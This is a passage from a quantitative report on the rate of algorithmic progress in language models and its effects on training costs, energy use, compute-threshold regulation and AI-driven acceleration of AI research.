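The difficulty would remain even with many more models. If every developer increased its training computation exactly 4.5-fold each year, knowing a model's release date would be the same as knowing its computation. The yearly gain of 0.55 units could then come entirely from computation, if k were 0.37, or almost entirely from better methods, if k were close to zero. These explanations and every combination in between would fit the data equally well.

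To separate the effects of computation and release date, a statistical analysis relies on models that depart from the trend. But these models are often unusual in other ways. For example, a small model from 2025 may score highly because it learned from a larger teacher model. When Ho and colleagues fitted computation and release date together in an ordinary regression, they estimated progress at 20 times a year instead of 6, with an interval of 7 to 40.

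Differences between developers cause a similar problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any time. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to computation. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

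Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Even within a company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The regression includes an average difference between developers but holds it constant over time.

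Scale-dependent innovations make the problem worse, because their benefit appears only when training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over 11 years, or 2.1 times a year, for a developer whose budget grew with the field. For a developer with a fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only 20 times, or 1.3 times a year. A time term cannot separate the effect of a new method from that of an older one that has become more useful at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing budgets, rather than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress.

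### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability that an existing model has. Researchers can observe it directly by finding later models that match an earlier one. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how much computation it would have taken to reach the newest capabilities with older methods, because no one trained a model that way.

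Catch-up progress is usually faster. Later developers can learn from the first model's output, and they know the goal is achievable. The first developer to reach a capability may also have used far more computation than necessary in order to be first.

In the results of Mertens and colleagues, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on how progress is defined. Their 7.5-fold gain is the average improvement across the field. The least computation needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. If each fall took the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the rates are about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for the average improvement.

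Part of this difference comes from looking only at the most efficient model. Adding models to a dataset can lower the minimum computation but never raise it, so the minimum can fall simply because more developers publish models. A model whose computation is badly underestimated can also set a false minimum. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave rates as high as 200 times a year because of such errors.

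Individual score levels can give extreme results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a rate of 8.6 times a year for scores of at least 20, 16.5 for at least 40, and about 30,000 for at least 45. The first model recorded at the 45 level was xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with about a tenth of the estimated computation. The gap reflects Grok 3's heavy use of computation rather than a tenfold improvement in methods within a week, although the rate for this level stays very high even without Grok 3.

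Leaving out this one level lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold a year, so the median of 16-fold is the better summary. One critic called the method unreliable but predicted that the computation needed to reach one high score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, close to the author's prediction of 20-fold. Both predictions are about catch-up progress on benchmarks, so the rate at the frontier could still be lower.

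### What the estimates count as progress

Estimates of the computation used to train a distilled model usually leave out its teacher's computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, an apparent 33-fold gain. Leaving out the teacher can make sense when measuring catch-up progress, because later developers often have access to one, but it is misleading when measuring frontier progress.

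Excluding known distilled models made little difference in Ho and colleagues' data, raising the estimated rate from about 5× to 6× per year. But companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably remained after the exclusion.

Reasoning models shift computation from training to use. A MIRI author compared Qwen2.5-72B with a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about 7.5 months later. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training computation, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, and the two models were about equally capable before post-training. An estimate that counts only training computation attributes the whole improvement to algorithmic progress.

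The same estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress, which is why Ho's review prefers the term "software progress". But *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns against attributing too much to better text. A copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original with less than a tenth as many training tokens, but the original's training probably repeated the same text about ten times. The paper's guess is that better text alone, with the amount of text held fixed, accounts for a gain of 2 to 4 times.

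Training aimed at particular tests can raise scores without improving general ability as much. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies had reported results on with benchmarks they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could have been due to chance. Mertens and colleagues found a stronger sign of specialisation. When they repeated their analysis with a mathematics benchmark, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold.

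A single estimate can include all of these effects, so a researcher can't correct for them by simply multiplying a separate factor for each. For example, excluding distilled models also removes many models trained on the best synthetic data.

### Which estimate to use

Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating how soon a less well-funded developer could match one of today's models. The evidence suggests a rate of roughly 10 to 20 times a year on benchmarks, with a wide margin of error. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, uses a range of 3 to 60 for how quickly dangerous models could become possible on small, unmonitored clusters of chips. That range is reasonable for this question. The safety report's range of 2 to 6 would probably overstate how much time governments have.

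For the most capable models, rates of about 3 to 6 times a year are better supported. These estimates use different measures of capability, but all of them have difficulty separating the effects of better algorithms from those of more computation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer with a small, fixed budget can expect slower progress, since experiments at that scale give rates of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year on fixed text and perhaps 2.2 with better data.

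Some of the apparent agreement also comes from comparing estimates of different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures: a halving time of eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a fourfold improvement a year, and a threefold improvement a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure measures the cost of running finished models, so it can't confirm a rate for training.

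### What a controlled experiment would have to do

A better experiment would use two training recipes, for example one from 2023 and one from 2026, to train models of several sizes. It would combine each recipe with both an old and a new text collection, to separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. Researchers would have to tune the old recipe as carefully as the new one and count the computation used for teacher models, synthetic data and post-training.

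Using several sizes matters most, because it shows whether the gain grows with scale. The results should be curves of capability against computation, so readers can calculate the gain for any budget or target. Tests that neither recipe's developers could have trained for would reduce the effect of specialisation.

A large AI company could afford such an experiment. Runs of 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would take a total of about 7,800 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. Repeating them for four combinations of recipe and text would take about 31,000. Even if tuning multiplied that by ten, the total would be only about 7% of the 4.4 million chip-hours in the example run. The largest run in the experiment would still be about 600 times smaller than the example run, so researchers would have to extrapolate, but much less far than Gundlach and colleagues did.

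## Whether efficiency lowers training bills and energy use

Better algorithms make existing capabilities cheaper to reach, but the largest training runs have become more expensive. Developers have mostly used the savings to train more capable models.

### Old capabilities and record runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training computation of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, training costs would rise about 3.4-fold a year (5 divided by 1.49), close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold.

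The cost of a fixed capability moves the other way. If algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed threefold a year, which is near the low end of the better-supported rates, and chips keep improving at the same pace, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. Starting from a run that costs $100 million, the two trends diverge quickly:

| | Now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
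| Matching today's capability | $100 million | $22 million | $5 million |
| The largest run | $100 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion |

Company spending has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they are higher than the cost of training alone.

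### What a gain saves on one run

Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, with $2 as the typical rate, when it estimated OpenAI's costs for 2024. At $2, the 4.4 million chip-hours of the example run cost $8.8 million. Rental prices change, but a different price would change the cost and the savings by the same percentage. The last column uses the International AI Safety Report's figure of $500 million for a frontier run.

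| Gain | Example run at $2 an hour | Example run at $3 an hour | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.8 million | $13.2 million | $500 million |
| 1% less time | $8.7 million | $13.1 million | $495 million |
| Threefold | $2.9 million | $4.4 million | $167 million |

A 1% gain, the size of AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training, saves $88,000 on the example run and $5 million on the frontier run. That can easily pay for the engineering work, but it hardly changes who can afford to train a model, whereas a threefold gain does.

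A company that owns its chips saves less cash from a faster training run than one that rents them. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the company spreads the initial cost over five years, operation accounts for only about a tenth of the annual total. The company has already paid for the chips, so the main benefit of finishing a run early is that it can use them for other work.

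Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Strassen's method reduces arithmetic, which accounts for less of that cost, but needs more memory.

Final training runs are also a small part of what a developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, most of it for experiments. It also estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days. At the midpoints of these ranges and $2.25 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $480 million. Cutting that cost by two-thirds would have saved about $320 million, or 6% of the $5 billion. A better kernel would usually speed up the experiments too, but a scale-dependent innovation might help them little because most are small.

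### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known claim of cheap training is DeepSeek's report that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million. In its technical report, the company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, adapting the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the hardware, a cluster of 2,048 chips that would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. It does not include the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which produced part of the post-training data.

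The figure is plausible as the cost of a final run. Pretraining cost $5.3 million and took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about half the example run's total. That is $1.6 million per 10^24 FLOP, compared with $1.4 million for the example run. DeepSeek's run cost less because it needed fewer operations, mainly due to DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. Its cost per operation was not unusually low, even with 8-bit training.

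DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers one final training run, so the right comparison is with another company's final run, not with OpenAI's $5 billion for a year of research. The largest Llama 3 model took about 11 times as many chip-hours, which would cost roughly $60 million at the same price per chip-hour.

### The rebound effect

When people can use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

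The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) shows that total spending rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above 1. The same limit applies to computation. Suppose a new method needs g times less computation for the same output, and the price falls by the same factor. With a constant elasticity ε, demand grows by a factor of g^ε, so total computation changes by

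g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1).

If efficiency triples, total computation falls to 58% of its old level when the elasticity is 0.5. It stays the same when the elasticity is 1, because growing demand offsets the entire saving, and rises by 73% when the elasticity is 1.5.

Most claims that the elasticity of demand for AI is above this limit are not based on direct measurement. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that it will be, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an elasticity of 1.42, but that figure comes from a simulated market in which the price halves, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

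Market data fit this pattern but don't establish its cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling steeply while usage grows even faster, so total spending keeps rising. But usage may also be growing because models have improved and more companies have learned to use them. Suppose the price falls tenfold and usage rises 40-fold. A price elasticity of 1.6 could explain the whole increase. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise usage only 3.2-fold, but better models and new customers could account for the remaining 13-fold increase.

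The evidence that efficiency does not reduce total computing use is stronger for the short run. Axios reported in April 2026 that even record investment was not providing enough computing to meet demand. When chips are scarce, a company uses any time it saves to run the next job, so total use stays at the limit of the available hardware. Over several years, efficiency could still lead companies to order fewer chips, but so far they have ordered more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Greater efficiency probably raises demand enough to use up the savings, but no one has shown how much demand rises.

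Faster matrix multiplication has a small effect in either direction. Even with an elasticity of 2, a 1% efficiency gain would raise total computation by 1%, too little to notice beside fivefold annual growth in training runs.

### Why GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5

A large enough efficiency gain can reduce the computation a developer uses for its next training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times more computation than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

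The main reason was new post-training methods for reasoning models. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pretraining costs fall from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training costs stay at $2 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold figure on limited data, and the size of the effect varies between benchmarks.

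OpenAI could have built an even better model by applying the methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. The company would have needed more experiments, more computation for each and more high-quality training problems, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

OpenAI's total bill probably rose even though the final training run became smaller, because spending on experiments grew. According to press reports of the company's projections, its spending on research and development computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

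Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Developers could increase post-training at little extra cost while it was a small share of a run's computation, but once it takes as much computation as pretraining, tripling it doubles the cost of the run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more computation than GPT-4.5. Its estimate for the largest runs in November 2026 was still fivefold growth a year.

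The largest training runs do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4. The cost of training the best available model can therefore rise more slowly than the cost of the largest run.

### Price per token and price per task

The prices of finished models show a similar split between old and new capabilities. *The Price of Progress* multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time, then compares the models that offered the best score for their price. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (90% interval 5.3 to 25.9).

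Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available at the time on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer answers also make training with reinforcement learning more expensive.

Prices per token can overstate the savings. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a newer model writes five times as many tokens, a task costs half as much. Epoch AI found that the token price of a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* found lower rates, which it attributes partly to counting the tokens used and partly to covering a later period and more models.

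*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, even per token. The study combines 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. At constant capability, the token price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10 to 59%). Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, while the prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. The constant-capability price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

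A 40% annual fall in price is a factor of only 1.7. One reason for the gap with *The Price of Progress* is that Zhu's index averages over all listed models, while the earlier study follows the best deals. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because in Zhu's data the lowest price for a model above each of two fixed capability levels fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. Zhu's estimate of the annual decline also ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how the capability scale treats measurement error and whether it includes six suspect benchmarks.

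Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task has fallen, and withdrew the result of an earlier version. The test is weak because Zhu applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute that estimate. Tasks that AI could already do have probably become much cheaper for users who choose the best deal, but how quickly is uncertain.

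A task can also cost more because it involves more work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs have risen mainly because models complete longer tasks. On tasks of the length that frontier models complete successfully half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and this share has not increased.

### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of a training bill. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling, the example run uses about 6.2 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $490,000, or 6% of the $8.8 million.

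Arithmetic uses only part of that electricity. A chip also uses energy to move numbers between memory and its arithmetic units, and it draws some power when idle. The processors, network and cooling around it use more. Cutting the number of operations therefore does not reduce energy use in proportion, and it can even increase it.

Suppose arithmetic takes 40% of the energy and everything else draws constant power. Removing an eighth of the operations saves 5% of the energy if the run takes as long as before. But in the earlier estimate, one level of Strassen's method took about 12% longer to compute the 16,384-by-16,384 product on an H100. Arithmetic would then use 35% of the original energy and everything else 67%, so the total would rise by 2% despite the fewer operations.

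FlashAttention probably lowers energy use, because its extra operations use less energy than it saves by moving less data and finishing sooner. But when a kernel gets faster, its energy use usually falls less than its running time, because a busier chip draws more power.

Newer chips save energy mainly through smaller number formats. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the B300 at up to 1,400. At these limits, the B300 performs only 14% more 16-bit operations per watt than the H100. The B300's peak 4-bit performance per watt is 3.8 times the H100's peak 8-bit performance per watt.

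Total electricity use has almost certainly grown. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate, dated 18 November 2026, that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If chips were equally busy in both years, energy per operation would have had to fall by 62% to keep electricity use flat. Energy efficiency improves much more slowly than that within one number format, so AI chips probably used about twice as much electricity as a year earlier. The largest AI data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, according to *Trends in AI*. Running at one gigawatt for a year takes 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about 1,400 times as much as the example run.

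More efficient training affects only part of AI's electricity use. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that running finished models used 60 to 70% of AI electricity in 2024. OpenAI, however, spent only $1.8 billion of its roughly $6.8 billion in computing costs that year on running models. These figures can both be right, because many other companies run models without training any, and OpenAI's figure leaves out Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models.

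### Followers, leaders and compute thresholds

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a fall in the cost of reaching a given capability. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of that quality. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same budget, so the developer with the largest budget can still reach new capabilities first.

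Suppose a leader spends $500 million on a model and a follower has $20 million. If the cost of matching that model falls 4.5-fold a year, the follower can afford to match it after about two years. The cost of matching an existing model usually falls faster than this. With catch-up progress of 10- to 20-fold a year, and cheaper chips, the wait is about one year. The follower also needs skilled engineers and good data, which are not included in this calculation.

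Measured gaps between models are at the short end of this range or below it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Many open-weight developers have far more than $20 million, so the gap is weak evidence of how soon a small group could catch up.

Falling computation requirements create a problem for laws that use training computation to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. If the computation needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a model at the EU threshold with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. If it falls 10- to 20-fold a year,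 the developer needs between 5 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP after one year.

A fixed compute threshold can still identify the developers with the largest training runs, because those runs keep growing. It is less useful for tracking a particular capability. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but a lower threshold would cover more developers, including many whose models are harmless.

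Another weakness is that a model can be more capable than its predecessor with a smaller training run, as GPT-5 was. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's computation. Faster matrix multiplication is a much smaller problem. It leaves the nominal FLOP count unchanged, and one level of Strassen's method would reduce a count of executed operations by at most an eighth.

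According to *The Closing Window*, governments that wanted to prevent the training of dangerous models altogether would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. This approach would fail once a single consumer chip was enough to train such a model. The paper therefore also proposes restricting some research into better algorithms, and it classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

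## Whether efficiency speeds up AI capabilities and research

A developer that trains more efficiently can use the savings to train a more capable model. More capable models can then help researchers find better algorithms, run experiments and write faster kernels. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme outcome, in which AI systems compress years of AI progress into months or less. Whether this could happen with a fixed number of chips depends on how much efficiency gains improve models' capabilities, and how much those improvements speed up research.

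### From efficiency to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark scores into a single scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that

change in ECI ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth in training computation).

Doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds 15. Each additional point takes about 17% more computation, however much a developer already uses. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

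The same formula gives the effect of better algorithms if effective compute replaces training computation. The table applies the formula to gains from earlier sections, assuming the developer uses the whole saving for a larger run.

| Gain | Growth in effective compute | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | 1.01 | under 0.1 |
| One level of Strassen's method, with no overhead | 1.10 | 0.6 |
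| Nvidia's software improvements for DeepSeek-V3 | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| Matrix products that take no time at all | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| One year of threefold algorithmic progress | 3 | 7.1 |
| One year of growth in the largest training runs | 5 | 10.5 |

Even free matrix multiplication would add only slightly more than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, and developers could collect that gain only once.

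The figure of 6.5 may be too high, because it comes from comparing models of different ages. When Ho and colleagues compared only models of the same generation, computation had about a quarter less effect. A similar correction would lower 6.5 to about 5.

The formula also treats algorithms and computation as interchangeable, although many innovations help mainly in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with another formula, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computation and A is algorithmic efficiency. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows too, so a burst of algorithmic discoveries would not raise capability until developers had more chips. But they also suggest that developers found methods for large runs because their runs kept growing. With a fixed supply of chips, developers might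 look for methods that suit smaller runs.

A developer can also use the savings to run an existing model more cheaply. Halving the cost of running a model doubles the number of tasks it can do for the same money, but does not add new kinds of tasks. For example, running a second copy usually does not help if the model cannot manage a month-long project.

### The feedback loop as a product

Better algorithms make models more capable, which adds to research effort, which leads to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Research effort here combines the work of people and AI systems with the computation used for experiments. The loop sustains itself if

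(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It accounts for good ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose new hires raise research effort by 10%, the return to research is 1 and the whole product is 0.6. The resulting improvements in AI add another 6% to research effort, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of 25%. Feedback therefore makes progress faster even when it is too weak to sustain itself. If the product is 1.2, the additions keep growing, from 12% to 14.4% to 17.3% and so on, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

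Progress can slow down even when machines do all the research, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Full automation therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

### Why the loop is probably still too weak

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computation for experiments have each roughly tripled each year. With a response of 6.5 ECI points to efficiency, the loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would have met this condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

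The paper estimates that the actual gain in engineers' speed is no more than about 9% per point. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is 9% per point, compounded, which gives a product of about 0.6.

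The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rates of algorithmic progress:

| Assumption | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15% |
| Response of capability to efficiency is 5 | 20% |
| Algorithmic progress is 2.1-fold a year | 23% |
| Algorithmic progress is tenfold a year | 7% |

With tenfold algorithmic progress, the estimated 9% would be enough. However, analyses that find such fast progress usually also find that computation affects capability less, which would raise the threshold again.

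The 9% is also probably too high. It relies on engineers' reports of a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point. Labor is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the cost, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

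However, an average over 16 points can obscure a recent jump. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the baseline threshold. But this calculation assumes the engineers' estimate is accurate and ignores the other research inputs. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough, but is getting stronger, is reasonable.

### How an acceleration could stall

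Even a product above 1 can fall again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". For example, AI could help more with kernels because engineers can test them quickly, but kernel efficiency has a limit. New architectures might offer larger gains, but testing them is slower and more expensive. By Amdahl's law, the parts of training that AI cannot improve also limit the total gain.

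AI systems might become excellent at optimising code and other tasks with quick, clear results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Algorithms would then improve rapidly without a similar acceleration in the wider economy. These systems could still discover a method that makes AI more broadly capable, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

In another feedback loop, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to train still better models. This can raise capability even if algorithms stop improving, but building data centres takes much longer than changing software. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but have not yet estimated its strength.

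### Capability and efficiency in research

Most growth models add up all research effort, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli argues that this is implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that can only partly replace one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computation on those tasks. This computation is used to run finished models, not to train them.

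The research speedup is limited by both the share of tasks AI can do and the computation available to run it. Under the paper's main assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computation raises research output at most 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do every task but the available chips can run only enough AI to match the work of the existing staff, output can at most double.

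Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if two returns are above 1. The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms of these gives a return of 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Measuring capability takes more steps. The time horizon METR measures has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computation. To convert longer horizons into a share of research, the paper uses the lengths of METR's test tasks and finds that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work. These figures give a return of 3.45.

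To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs:

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The input ranges reflect the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from a time when AI did little of the research. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of combinations.

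The high capability estimate is uncertain, partly because it relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, which is still above 1. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four sources, one of which implies hardly any progress. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of the falling price of running models, which is the most direct measure. Using that study alone would give a return of 1.36. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

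These returns compare growth rates, so a single improvement matters little. A kernel that makes models 10% cheaper to run adds about 10% to the supply of AI research once. To sustain an acceleration, researchers would have to keep finding such gains fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

### After full automation

If AI could do every research task, doubling efficiency would double the number of AI researchers a company could run. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research were above 1. Tadepalli quotes published estimates of this return that range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

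Chan and colleagues calculate what a return above 1 could mean. They average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI for three areas of AI research, and assume efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If efficiency initially grows threefold a year instead, the nine doublings take about 29 months.

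The calculation cannot hold for long because it implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is physically impossible. Chan and colleagues also point out that the return could be lower with a fixed number of chips, because some of the historical progress may have depended on increasingly large training runs. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining.

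### Can researchers replace experiments?

The calculation also assumes that AI researchers would not run short of chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 to 200 million. But they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

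Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. The table shows how much research effort would grow with 1,000 times as many researchers and the same amount of computation, if both inputs initially matter equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
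|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace researchers with computation, they should respond by using far more computation per researcher.

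The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. This suggests that a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

The second version of the analysis counts experiments instead of operations. As the largest models grow, experiments near their size take more computation, so each experiment can become more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

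The second version is particularly important for the effect of better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu note that efficiency gains improve experiments and the final training run equally. If a company has enough chips for three full-size experiments, it will still have enough for only three after algorithms improve, as long as it keeps spending its whole training budget on its largest model. Each experiment would need fewer chips only if the company stopped making that model more ambitious.

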